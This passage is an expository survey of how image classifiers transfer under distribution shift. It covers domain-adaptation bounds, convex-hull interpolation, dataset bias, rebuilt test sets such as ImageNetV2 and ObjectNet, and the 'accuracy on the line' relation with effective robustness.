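The training-distribution error is the ordinary one, which a held-out test set can estimate.

The divergence d(p, q) measures how much the two distributions differ, using the classifiers in H. Any two of these classifiers disagree on some fraction of images from p and some fraction of images from q. The divergence is twice the largest gap between these two fractions, over all pairs of classifiers in H. Computing it requires no labels.

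The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of error under p and error under q that a single classifier in H can achieve. If no classifier in H can classify both photographs and drawings accurately, λ is large, and training on photographs can't be expected to produce a good classifier of drawings.

To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that achieves λ. The error of h in use is at most the error of h* in use plus the rate at which h and h* disagree there. By the definition of the divergence, that rate exceeds their rate of disagreement under p by at most ½ d(p, q). Their rate of disagreement under p is at most the sum of their errors under p. Adding these up gives the bound. If the training-distribution error is 5%, half the divergence is 10% and λ is 4%, the error in use is at most 19%.

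For deep networks, the bound is usually much looser. One can estimate a closely related divergence by training a classifier to separate training images from images in use. If it misclassifies 1% of each, half the divergence is 0.98, and the bound allows an error of 98% before adding the other terms. A flexible network will easily separate photographs from drawings, if only by paper texture, even if the animal classifier ignores that texture. The bound is loose because it must cover the worst pair of classifiers in the family, including pairs that training would never produce.

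Estimating the divergence from a finite sample adds another term,

4 · √[ (2v · ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m ],

where m is the number of unlabelled images from each distribution, δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails, and v is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. Suppose v is 25 million, about the number of parameters in a ResNet-50. With 1.28 million images, the term is about 96, although an error rate can't exceed 1. To bring it down to 0.1 would take more than 2 trillion images from each distribution.

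Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, took the existing bounds that looked most usable and tested them on image classification. All were vacuous, meaning too high to guarantee anything. Much of the looseness came from sample-size terms like the one above, and newer methods that adapt to the data tightened the bounds greatly. A vacuous bound doesn't mean the classifier will fail, since its actual error may be far below the bound.

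λ poses a different difficulty, because nobody can measure it without labelled images from the distribution in use. One might hope to drop it, or the divergence, by assuming that every image keeps its label. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues proved that this doesn't work:

| What the learner may assume, besides fixed labels | Is success guaranteed? |
|---|---|
| Small λ only | No |
| Small divergence only | No |
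| Small λ and small divergence | Yes, even without the fixed labels |

In both of the "No" rows, for every learning method and any number of examples, some labelling rule gives an error in use of at least 50% with a probability of at least one half. The alternating points show why a small divergence isn't enough. If all the training inputs are camels and all the inputs in use, which lie between them, are cows, the divergence is tiny because no threshold can separate two such finely mixed sets. But a learner trained only on camels has no basis for answering "cow".

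These theorems rule out guarantees for learners with no labels from the distribution in use. They don't imply that learners usually fail, since the rules in the proofs are chosen to make them fail. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner (2012) proved that, in one setting, unlabelled images reduce the number of labelled training examples needed.

The bound inspired a popular group of methods that try to shrink the divergence by training a network to produce similar internal features for both distributions. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet Des Combes and colleagues, 2019) constructs a counterexample in which matched features and a low training-distribution error still don't produce transfer. This could happen if a network gave drawings of camels the same features as photographs of cows, and drawings of cows the same features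 as photographs of camels. The features would match perfectly, but every drawing would get the wrong label.

### Inside or outside the convex hull

None of these results depends on where the new pictures lie relative to the training images. A common intuition is that networks do well between their training points and badly beyond them. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, tested this using the convex hull. An image x lies in the hull of the training images x₁, …, xₙ if

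x = a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ, with every aᵢ at least 0 and all of them adding up to 1.

An image x is inside the convex hull of the training photographs if one could produce it exactly by laying those photographs over each other at various strengths, as in a multiple exposure. Under this definition, a prediction is interpolation if the image is inside the hull and extrapolation if it is outside.

They state that when d is large and points are drawn evenly from a ball in d dimensions, a new point almost surely falls inside the convex hull of the samples if there are more than 2^(d/2)/d samples, and outside it if there are fewer. The threshold is about 1,100 samples for d = 30 and about 10^13 for d = 100.

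This appears to be a misreading of an older theorem about whether any sampled point lies inside the hull of the others. The chance that a new point lands inside is instead the share of the ball's volume that the hull fills, and filling most of a ball takes far more points. *Random Volumes in d-dimensional Polytopes* (2020) puts the number needed at roughly d^(d/2), and *Phase transition for the volume of high-dimensional random polytopes* (Bonnet, Kabluchko and Turchi, 2019) also puts it at d^(d/2) or above. That is about 10^22 points for d = 30 and 10^100 for d = 100. For a cube, a number that grows exponentially with d is enough. Photographs fill neither a ball nor a cube, so none of these figures applies to them directly, but the correction strengthens the claim that new points usually fall outside the hull.

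The experiments don't rely on the theorem. Balestriero and colleagues took 50,000 training images from MNIST, 50,000 from CIFAR and a million from ImageNet, and converted each image into 512 numbers, either by a random linear map or with a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. They then kept 10, 20 or 30 of the numbers and counted the test images inside the hull:

| Data and representation | 10 numbers | 20 numbers | 30 numbers |
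|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, random map | 83% | 12% | 0% |
| CIFAR, random map | 89% | 41% | 15% |
| ImageNet, random map | 81% | 48% | 22% |
| MNIST, trained network | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR, trained network | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet, trained network | 90% | 26% | 1% |

When each image is described by 30 numbers, most test images are outside, even though all three training sets contain far more than 1,100 images. The share of test images inside also fell exponentially as the number of raw pixels grew, whether the pixels came from small central patches or shrunken images.

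A low intrinsic dimension doesn't change this. Balestriero and colleagues generated points along a single curve that bends through many dimensions, and the number of samples needed still grew exponentially with the number of those dimensions. The number needed depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains all the data.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, objects that the hull should be measured along the curved surface, not in the flat space around it. For example, a point on a circular arc can lie between two others along the arc, but it does not lie on the straight line that joins them.

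One experiment used small networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, each with 128 units in the last hidden layer. A second network, an autoencoder, compressed the activity of those units into 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers and then reconstructed it. Eight numbers, and sometimes four, were enough for the classifier to keep its accuracy when it ran on the reconstructed activity. In these compressed spaces, nearly all the test images were inside the convex hull of the training images, but with 16 numbers about half were.

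Whether a test image counts as interpolation depends on the coordinates used to represent it. Tens of thousands of points in four dimensions will enclose nearly any new point from the same source, which makes the finding less surprising.

Bonnasse-Gahot's comparison with each image described by 16 numbers is more informative. He tested how well hull membership and distance to the nearest training image predicted whether the network would classify a test image correctly. Distance was the better predictor, and the effect of hull membership was inconsistent across datasets and networks. Test images close to a training image were usually classified correctly even outside the hull, and distant ones were more prone to error even inside it. The exception, for some measures of distance, was the weakest type of network on CIFAR-10. However, distance in the last hidden layer depends on the classifier.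 The network has already separated the classes by that layer, so an image that is ambiguous to it will tend to lie far from the others. All the test images also came from the same source as the training images, so the result may not extend to drawings or new cameras.

Yousefzadeh and Mollick (2021), in *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models*, measured how far outside the hull test images lie, and in which direction. For CIFAR-10, the distances ranged from 1% to 27% of the hull's diameter. When they replaced each test image with the nearest point of the hull, a trained network's accuracy fell from above 90% to 33%. The images and their replacements tended to differ in the object pictured, so the part of an image outside the hull seems to contain much of the information that identifies its class. But some of the fall could be because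 the replacements are vague blends, which people also struggle to recognise and which the network never trained on.

All of the original test images lay outside the hull, and the network still classified over 90% of them correctly, so having to extrapolate beyond the hull cannot by itself explain its failures on drawings or on beaches.

### Assumptions that would license transfer

Smoothness is the most familiar assumption, but it needs a numerical limit on how fast the correct score can change. If the correct score for a class changes by at most L per unit of distance, then at a distance r from a training image it is within L · r of its value at that image. In the sine example, L = 1 excludes the polynomial, which becomes much steeper beyond π, but still permits many other continuations. The guarantee weakens steadily with distance, and for images that distance can't be measured in raw pixels,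 because shifting a photograph of a cow slightly to one side can put it far from the original.

Much stronger smoothness allows prediction much further outside the sampled region. A holomorphic function equals a convergent power series near every point, and its exact values on even a small region determine the whole function. *Into the danger zone* (2026) derives rates at which the error of a learned holomorphic function shrinks on test points well outside the training range. The rates depend on how regular the function is and how far the test points extend, but not on how the test points are distributed within that range. The test range must be known in advance to use the method. The theory addresses problems in scientific computing, and the link between pixels and the label "cow" is probably not regular enough for it to apply.

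Invariance, the assumption that some change to an image never alters its label, can bring a distant image into the sampled region. Aguilar and colleagues tested this on microscope images of lymph nodes from hospitals that stain tissue differently. They measured performance by the probability that a tumour image scores higher than a normal one. A network trained on three hospitals reached 0.998 on images from the same hospitals and 0.754 on images from a hospital left out of training. After they converted every image to a common stain, using a physical model of how dye absorbs light, the figure for the new hospital rose to 0.984. Standardising the colour channels of each image did as well, at 0.987, so the improvement came from discarding colour differences that don't indicate tumours and didn't depend on the physical model.

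*Towards Understanding Extrapolation* (2025) combines invariance with smoothness. It models an image as a function of hidden variables, some of which stay the same under the shift. It guarantees transfer under conditions that trade off how smooth the function is, how far the new images lie outside the training distribution's support, and how strongly the shift affects them. The conditions apply a single measure of smoothness to the whole function, and its authors concede that this may be too strict.

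Composition from parts is the remaining candidate. If shape and colour contribute separately to an image, examples that vary each one alone may determine unseen combinations. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) develops a method for this case.

Data from inside the sampled region can't confirm any of these assumptions, but a little data from just outside it can help. In 300 simulated trials with the sine, Aguilar and colleagues chose among four sets of input features. They picked the right set 81% of the time when they tested on held-out points from within the training range, and every time when they tested on points just beyond it. A partly correct assumption can be worse than none. In a periodic problem with four interacting variables, a network given the correct periodic features for only some of the variables had errors of 0.50 to 0.60 outside the training range, compared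 with 0.35 for a network given none.

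## Tests on newly collected photographs

The most direct way to find out whether a classifier transfers is to test it on photographs collected by other people or after it was trained.

### Telling datasets apart

Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, trained a simple classifier to identify which of 12 datasets an image came from, using 1,000 images from each. On new images, it identified the dataset correctly 39% of the time, against 8% for guessing. Part of this was expected, because some datasets contained street scenes and others single objects. But a classifier given only cars cropped from five of the datasets still identified the source 61% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Caltech-101 mostly had side views, ImageNet had many racing cars, and in LabelMe small objects often hid part of the car.

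They then trained car classifiers on each of six datasets and tested every classifier on all six. The score was average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high when a classifier ranks images with cars above images without them. It averaged 53.4 when the training and test images came from the same dataset and 27.5 when they came from different datasets. Each test set counts equally in both averages, so the drop can't be due to some test sets being harder than others.

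Differences in difficulty between test sets distort the figures for individual datasets. A classifier trained on ImageNet to recognise people scored 20.7 on ImageNet but averaged 33.9 on the other datasets, because it did very well on Caltech-101 and MSRC, the two easiest.

A car classifier also has to reject pictures without cars, and those differ between datasets too. In a further test, Torralba and Efros kept the cars or people from one dataset but drew the pictures without them from all six. Performance fell by about 20% for three popular datasets, apparently because the classifiers confused cars and people with things they had not been trained to reject.

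These classifiers used hand-designed features and at most 2,500 training images, but neural networks trained on far more images can also tell collections apart. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (Liu and He, 2024) repeated the naming game with a million training images from each of several modern collections. A network trained on YFCC (from the photo-sharing site Flickr), CC and DataComp (both from web pages) named the source of new images 84.7% of the time, against 33.3% for guessing. Adding LAION, WIT (from Wikipedia) and ImageNet to the pool gives 20 possible groups of three, and accuracy across these ranged from 62.8% to 92.7%. With all six collections at once, accuracy was 69.2%.

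Twenty volunteers, all with a background in machine learning, tried the first group of three. They could browse the labelled training images for as long as they liked, and they averaged 45.4%.

A network could have identified an image's dataset from traces of file compression or colour processing, so Liu and He blurred the images, added noise or reduced their resolution, and trained again each time. Accuracy fell but stayed high, and even at 32 by 32 pixels it was 68.4%. They also divided YFCC at random into three fake datasets. A network could memorise the assignments if there were few enough images, but it did no better than guessing on new ones. The real datasets must therefore differ in ways that carry over to new images.

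*Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) reports that YFCC has many outdoor scenes and people interacting, as one would expect from personal photo albums, while CC and DataComp have more advertisements and other graphics. DataComp has the fewest different objects per image, possibly because its makers selected images similar to those in ImageNet.

A network that can tell two datasets apart may still label objects equally well in both. The modern collections share no labels, so Liu and He couldn't test this directly. Instead, they trained networks to recognise altered copies of the same image, which requires no labels, and compared the losses. On new images from each dataset, the network trained on that dataset had the lowest loss. For ImageNet, the loss was 1.742 after training on ImageNet and between 1.970 and 2.097 after training on one of the others. So a gap remains,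 but these losses don't show how many labels would be wrong.

### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets by repeating the steps that had produced the old ones. They tried to make the distribution shift as small as possible.

For CIFAR-10, Recht et al. collected 2,000 new images from Tiny Images, the larger collection the original images came from. They matched the mix of search keywords within each class, and two graduate students on the team did the job of the original labellers. For ImageNet, they collected 10,000 new images, now known as ImageNetV2, by searching Flickr for photographs uploaded at around the same time as the originals. They paid crowd workers to check these photographs, using nearly the same instructions and page layout as the original ImageNet labelling. They then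 tested a wide range of existing classifiers on the new images, including some that predate deep learning.

| Classifier | Original test set | New test set |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: best network | 98.4% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-10: ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% |
| CIFAR-10: random features, no deep network | 85.6% | 73.1% |
| ImageNet: best network | 82.9% | 72.2% |
| ImageNet: ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% |
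| ImageNet: AlexNet (2012) | 56.5% | 44.0% |
| ImageNet: Fisher vectors, no deep network | 35.1% | 24.1% |

Every classifier did worse on the new images, by more than chance could explain.

Another possible cause of the drop in accuracy was overuse of the old test sets. For nearly ten years, researchers had kept the designs that scored well on the same test images, so those designs might have suited those images better than new ones. If so, the newest classifiers should have lost the most accuracy, because they had gone through the most rounds of selection. They lost slightly less than the older ones, and the ranking hardly changed. Each extra point of accuracy on the original test set went with about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on ImageNetV2. Recht and colleagues concede that overuse could still have lowered every classifier's accuracy by about the same amount, which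 this comparison wouldn't reveal.

That left a difference between the old and new images, and they looked for it in the work of the annotators. Each crowd worker saw a grid of 48 images with the name of a class and selected those that belonged to it. The selection frequency of an image is the share of workers who selected it. From the same pool of Flickr photographs, Recht and colleagues assembled three test sets with different selection frequencies:

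| How they chose the images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original images (ImageNetV2) | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The ten highest in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The original images had an average of 0.71. All three new sets contain correctly labelled photographs from the same website, yet accuracy varied by 14 points between them, which is about the gap between the best and worst convolutional networks built since AlexNet.

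Recht and colleagues conclude that classifiers have trouble with slightly harder images. In their small test on CIFAR-10, people had about the same average accuracy on the old and new images that were most difficult for the classifiers. If that held more widely, the new images would be harder for classifiers but not for people.

### A bias in the replication

Accuracy fell by almost 12 points on the new set, even though its selection frequencies supposedly matched the original's. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, argue that the frequencies didn't match. About ten workers judged each image, so the measured frequency was a noisy estimate of the true one, which is the share of workers who would select the image if a very large number judged it.

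Suppose there are only two kinds of image, unclear ones that half of all workers would select and clear ones that 90% would select. The new pool from Flickr has 900 unclear images and 100 clear ones. ImageNet's makers had already filtered their images, so a sample of 1,000 from ImageNet has 100 unclear and 900 clear. Ten workers look at each image, and we match the images that exactly eight of them select.

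An unclear image has a 4.4% chance of getting eight of ten votes, and a clear one has a 19.4% chance. In the new pool, about 40 unclear images and 19 clear ones get eight votes. In the ImageNet sample, about 4 unclear images and 174 clear ones do. All of these images have a measured frequency of 0.8, but the average true frequency is 0.63 for the new images and 0.89 for those from ImageNet, because most of the new ones are unclear images that got more votes than expected by chance.

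More workers would reduce the problem. In a simple model with smoothly varying frequencies, Engstrom and colleagues show that matching with n workers produces a mixture of the intended distribution and the unfiltered pool:

matched set = n/(n + c) · (ImageNet) + c/(n + c) · (pool),

where c depends on the shape of the two distributions. If c is 4, ten workers give a set that is 71% as intended and 29% like the raw pool. With 40 workers the unwanted part shrinks to 9%.

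Engstrom and colleagues then showed both test sets to new workers, 40 per image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones, whereas Recht and colleagues had measured 71% and 73%. Stricter screening of workers probably raised both of the later figures. Engstrom and colleagues' explanation also predicts that the accuracy gap will grow if the matching uses fewer votes per image. When they redid the matching with five of the original votes per image instead of ten, the gap grew from 12 to 14 points.

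To find out how much of the gap this explains, they reweighted the new images to match the original images' distribution of selection frequencies. With the uncorrected new measurements, the average drop fell from 11.7 points to 5.7. But even 40 votes are noisy, so this estimate still contains some of the bias. A standard statistical correction reduced the drop to 4.6 points, and a model of the true frequencies reduced it to 3.6, plus or minus 1.5. The last two figures depend on assumptions about how the bias shrinks with more workers and about the shape of the distributions, but all three estimates are less than half of the original drop.

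Classifiers score about 12 percentage points lower on ImageNetV2 than on the original ImageNet images. The reanalysis suggests that roughly 8 of those points come from images that people also find less clear. The rest may not all be a failure of transfer, because the correction for image clarity ignores that some workers select more images than others regardless of what the images show. The original images had also passed a round of annotation years earlier that the new ones did not go through. After the correction, it was no longer certain that better classifiers lose less accuracy on the new images.

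### Photographs taken for the test

Both of these test sets consist of photographs that people chose to put online, which tend to show objects from the usual side and in the usual place. For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid people to take new photographs in their homes. Each worker picked an available object from a list and was then told to put it in a particular room (kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom), turn it to one of 50 orientations, and photograph it from the top, the side or an angle of 45 degrees. The phone's camera screen showed a box with labelled faces to help the worker line up the object. The instructions described objects in words, adding rough sketches only for forks and spoons, to avoid suggesting a typical example.

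Nearly 6,000 workers sent in 95,824 photographs. The team discarded almost half of them, often because the worker had photographed a picture on a screen, and kept 50,000 in 313 classes. ImageNet also includes 113 of these classes.

On the classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet, six leading networks from 2012 to 2018 scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. ResNet-152 scored 29%. Retraining its last layer on 64 ObjectNet photographs per class raised this to 50%, so a small adjustment to the new source recovered only part of the lost accuracy.

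Barbu and colleagues attribute most of the drop to the three things they controlled. For ResNet-152, the gap between the best and worst setting was about 15 points for room, 20 for orientation and 15 for viewpoint. This breakdown is weaker evidence than it looks, because they ranked the settings from best to worst within each class before averaging over classes, which turns random variation into a gap. Each class has about 160 photographs, or about 40 per room. If a classifier were right 29% of the time in every room, its best room would still beat its worst by about 15 points on average by chance. The ranking affects the estimated share of the drop due to each cause, but not the overall drop.

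Object size and clutter may also lower accuracy. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) reports that accuracy rose by about 10 points when networks received only the part of the photograph containing the object. A follow-up, *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021), reports a gain of 10 to 15 points over the published scores, and of 20 to 30 points when the same program processed both the full and the cropped photographs. Accuracy on bananas rose from 26.9% to 70.3%. Even the larger gain doesn't close the gap to ImageNet, and the comparison favours ObjectNet because the ImageNet photographs were not cropped. Cropping both removes the background and enlarges the object, so these results don't show which change raised accuracy.

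*ImageNet-Hard* (2023) reports similar results for six networks on six test sets. Zooming each image to the best level removed many of the errors. Objects in both ObjectNet and ImageNet-A are mostly near the centre, so enlarging the middle of the image tends to help.

People did much better on ObjectNet than the networks of the time. In a preliminary test, seven annotators were about 95% correct, although they said which objects were present in a scene, which isn't quite the same as choosing one of ImageNet's thousand labels. The photographs they consistently got wrong showed unusual objects or views from which the object was hardly recognisable.

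### ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch

ImageNet-A contains 7,500 unaltered photographs from 200 ImageNet classes, chosen because the network ResNet-50 misclassified them. According to *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), the dataset's makers downloaded photographs from sites including Flickr and the nature site iNaturalist and ran them through the network. They deleted every photograph that it labelled correctly or for which it gave the correct class a confidence above 15%. This left 8,925 of 81,413 dragonfly photographs. They then manually removed photographs containing several objects, according to *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021).

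ResNet-50 scores about zero on ImageNet-A because the photographs were selected because it misclassified them, so its score doesn't measure how often it fails in general. It may well have labelled most of the dragonfly photographs originally collected correctly. Other networks' scores show whether different designs fail on the same photographs, and many did. But networks that resemble ResNet-50 are at a disadvantage, so ImageNet-A can't fairly rank them against very different ones.

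Keeping only the photographs that a classifier gets wrong also keeps mislabelled ones. Suppose 1% of the dragonfly photographs, about 814, showed something else. ResNet-50's predictions would differ from nearly all of those labels, so nearly all of the mislabelled photographs would pass the filter and make up about 9% of those remaining. The dataset's makers would have to find them by hand.

ImageNet-R (R for renditions) tests a change of style. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020) describes how the dataset's makers collected 30,000 images of 200 ImageNet classes, mainly by adding words such as "cartoon", "embroidery", "origami" and "tattoo" to Flickr searches. They left out most classes, partly because annotators would struggle to tell similar ones apart, such as Norwich and Norfolk terriers drawn as cartoons. ImageNet's annotators were told to avoid drawings and paintings, so most of these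 styles are rare in its training set. ImageNet-R is close to a pure diversity shift, although a few ImageNet classes, such as triceratops, already contain many renditions.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019) introduced ImageNet-Sketch in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*. It contains over 50,000 sketches covering all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The sketches show outlines but lack most colour and texture, which makes the dataset a narrower test than ImageNet-R. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) describes its styles as a subset of those in ImageNet-R. AlexNet's accuracy was 56.5% on ImageNet and 12% on the sketches, according to *Robust and Generalizable Visual Representation Learning via Random Convolutions* (2020). The sketch score is 120 times what guessing would achieve, so some of what AlexNet learned from photographs carried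 over.

### Later scores and their limits

Networks trained only on ImageNet no longer set the standard on any of these sets. Radford and colleagues compared CLIP with ResNet-101, an ImageNet-trained network that was equally accurate on ImageNet itself:

| Test set | ResNet-101 | CLIP (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| ObjectNet, shared classes | 32.6% | 72.3% |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7% | 77.1% |
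| ImageNet-R | 37.7% | 88.9% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2% | 60.2% |

Meta reports that Perception Encoder, a 2025 model of the same general type, scores about 80% on ImageNetV2, 88% on ObjectNet and 93% on ImageNet-A. The large drops of 2019 are therefore not a fixed limit of image classifiers. It is less clear how much of the improvement is transfer, since the web images used for training probably include pictures similar to the test photographs.

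At this level, label errors begin to matter. If 5% of a test set's labels are wrong, a perfect classifier scores about 95%, and any classifier that scores higher must be reproducing some of the errors. Engstrom and colleagues found images in ImageNet's validation set that none of 36 workers selected for their labelled class, and some of these appear to be mislabelled. *ImageNet-Hard* reports that for 0.39% of ImageNet images, no tested network gave the correct label at any level of zoom, and that most of these images were either rare or ambiguous. Differences of a percentage point or two between the best models may reflect how they label such images more than how well they classify unfamiliar ones.

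Test images may also be in the training data, because most of these test sets come from public websites that web-scale collections also draw on. Such overlap has occurred before on a smaller scale, between a popular set of bird photographs and ImageNet. Barbu and colleagues put a one-pixel red border around every ObjectNet photograph so that anyone can search a training set for copies, and they forbid training on the photographs.

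Exact copies of test images would have to be very common in the training data to explain the scores in the table. If a tenth of a test set were in the training data and the model classified all of those images correctly, an accuracy of 80% on the rest would give 82% overall. Training images that merely resemble the test images could have a much larger effect, and searching for exact copies won't find them.

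## How accuracy on familiar and shifted images is related across models

CLIP and ResNet-101 are equally accurate on ImageNet, but CLIP is about six points better on ImageNetV2. Two networks are too few to show which of them is unusual. A scatter plot of many models can show this, with each model plotted as a point by its in-distribution accuracy on the horizontal axis and its shifted accuracy on the vertical axis. If the points lie close to a line, in-distribution accuracy largely determines shifted accuracy, and any model far from the line needs a separate explanation.

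### The line

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions, ranging from unaltered photographs to artificial noise and blur. They fitted lines relating accuracy on familiar images to accuracy on shifted ones, using 78 standard models that were trained on the ImageNet competition set without special measures for robustness. The line accounted for practically all of the variation in shifted accuracy on ImageNetV2 and 95% of it on ObjectNet.

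When models' accuracy on ImageNet-A was plotted against their accuracy on ImageNet, the points followed a bent line, because ImageNet-A contains only photographs that ResNet-50 got wrong. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet scored close to the 0.5% expected from guessing. Among models more accurate than ResNet-50, each extra percentage point on ImageNet came with at least eight more on ImageNet-A.

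The lines are straight only after a change of scale. Taori and colleagues used the logit scale, and later work mostly uses the very similar probit scale. The probit scale replaces an accuracy p with Φ⁻¹(p), the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 76% becomes 0.71 and 97.7% becomes 2. A gain of 10 percentage points spans 0.25 units from 50% to 60%, but 1.10 units from 89% to 99%.

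Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and studied a wider range of shifts. In the table, R² is the share of variation in accuracy on shifted images that a straight line explains on the probit scale.

| Shift | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.2, a rebuilt test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 to CINIC-10, the same classes in images from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
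| CIFAR-10 to the same images with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet to ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images to later years, worst region of the world | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras to new cameras, networks pretrained on ImageNet | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras to new cameras, networks trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

On several of these shifts, old methods such as nearest-neighbour classifiers lay on the same line as modern networks. On CIFAR-10.2, changing a model's size, stopping its training early, or training it on a random subset of 1% to 80% of the images moved it only along the line. For such shifts, a better design improves accuracy on unfamiliar images only about as much as you would expect from its in-distribution accuracy.

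A high R² is easier to reach when the models range from very weak to very strong, as these do. Miller and colleagues also make the stricter conjecture that, for several of the shifts, the line predicts a model's shifted accuracy to within one percentage point if the model was trained in the ordinary way on the original training set alone.

### Effective robustness

Suppose the line has a slope of 1 and an intercept of −0.35 on the probit scale. For a model with an in-distribution accuracy of 76%, the expected shifted accuracy is

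Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.76) − 0.35) = Φ(0.706 − 0.35) = Φ(0.356) = 0.64.

If the model actually gets 70% of the shifted images right, it is 6 points above the line. Taori and colleagues call this difference the effective robustness:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where acc₁ is the in-distribution accuracy of model f, acc₂ is its shifted accuracy, and β is the curve fitted to the standard models.

The example is close to CLIP's actual results on ImageNetV2. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) fitted a line with a slope of 0.946 and an intercept of −0.309 to 50 ImageNet models. For a model with 76% accuracy on ImageNet, that line also predicts 64% on ImageNetV2, about six points below CLIP's score.

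The size of the drop in accuracy is a poor measure of effective robustness. On the line in the example, a model at 50% falls 14 points to 36% and a model at 95% falls 5 points to 90%, although neither has any effective robustness.

High effective robustness doesn't by itself make a model useful. Taori and colleagues compare a model whose accuracy falls from 80% on familiar images to 75% on shifted ones with a model whose accuracy falls from 90% to 76%. Relative to the line in the example, the first has an effective robustness of about +6 points and the second about −6. But the second is more accurate on both test sets, so most users should prefer it.

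Miller and colleagues point out that making a model less accurate can even increase its effective robustness. Suppose a model on the example line has accuracies of 90% on familiar images and 82.4% on shifted ones. If half of its answers, chosen at random, are replaced with random guesses among 1,000 classes, its accuracies fall to about 45.1% and 41.3%. A model on the line with 45.1% accuracy on familiar images would have 31.8% on shifted ones, so the altered model has an effective robustness of 9.5 points.

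Taori and colleagues therefore add a second measure, relative robustness, which is the change in shifted accuracy that a training method causes. The two measures can give conflicting results. Networks trained to resist small, deliberately harmful pixel changes had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on a test of neighbouring video frames. But this training lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on the hardest frames by 8.5 points on average.

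Few models in the collection were far above the line on ImageNetV2. The main exceptions among the accurate models were trained on much more data, and their effective robustness was only 1 to 2 points. A ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.23 points.

These values depend on which models define the line. If a different set of reference models gave an intercept of −0.20, the expected shifted accuracy for a model at 76% would be 69.4%, and the effective robustness would fall from 6 points to 0.6.

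Miller and colleagues found a real case of this with CIFAR-10 and its rebuilt test set. ImageNet has classes that match CIFAR-10's, so they ran ImageNet-trained networks on both test sets without training them on CIFAR-10. Their accuracies fell on a separate line, closer to equal accuracy on the two sets than the line for networks trained on CIFAR-10. CLIP lay between the two lines, so its effective robustness is positive relative to the CIFAR-10-trained networks and negative relative to the ImageNet-trained ones.

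That result also suggests that some of the usual drop occurs because networks trained on CIFAR-10 adapt to its peculiarities. The ImageNet-trained networks had no chance to do this, yet their accuracy still fell on the new images, so adaptation can't be the whole cause. Calling ImageNet or CIFAR-10 "in-distribution" is similarly loose for a model such as CLIP, whose training images came from elsewhere. CLIP lies above the line partly because its accuracy on the original test set wasn't raised by training on images from the same source.

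### Why there might be a line

Learning-theory bounds on shifted error allow shifted accuracy to vary widely, so they don't explain such a tight relation. Miller and colleagues offer a simple model that produces it. The model has two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and the images of each class form a round Gaussian cloud in d dimensions, centred at μ·y with standard deviation σ. The shift replaces μ with αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random unit vector, and σ with γσ.

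A linear classifier with weights θ answers with the sign of θ · x. On the original images its accuracy is Φ(θ · μ / (σ‖θ‖)). Putting the new centre and spread into the same formula gives

Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(in-distribution accuracy) + (β/(γσ)) · cos(θ, Δ).

Classifiers with equal in-distribution accuracy can differ only in the last term. In a space of many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed one, so the cosine is typically about 1/√d, or 0.003 for 100,000 dimensions. Dropping this term leaves a straight line with slope α/γ. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a classifier with 90% in-distribution accuracy falls to about 82% on the shifted images.

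The argument holds only if Δ is independent of the classifier. It fails if the shift is chosen to defeat a particular classifier, and it can fail if a classifier was pretrained on data that contain information about the shift. The line in the theoretical model also passes through 50% on both axes, so it doesn't account for the intercept of about −0.3 on ImageNetV2.

But it did lead to a successful test. Real images vary much more in some directions than in others. If the shift scales up this variation equally in all directions, the linear relationship holds. Noise of equal strength in every direction does the most harm to classifiers that rely on directions in which images normally vary little, so classifiers with equal in-distribution accuracy should differ in accuracy on the noisy images. Miller and colleagues added such noise to CIFAR-10 and got an R² of only 0.44. When they gave the noise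 the same pattern of variation as the CIFAR-10 images, R² rose to 0.93.

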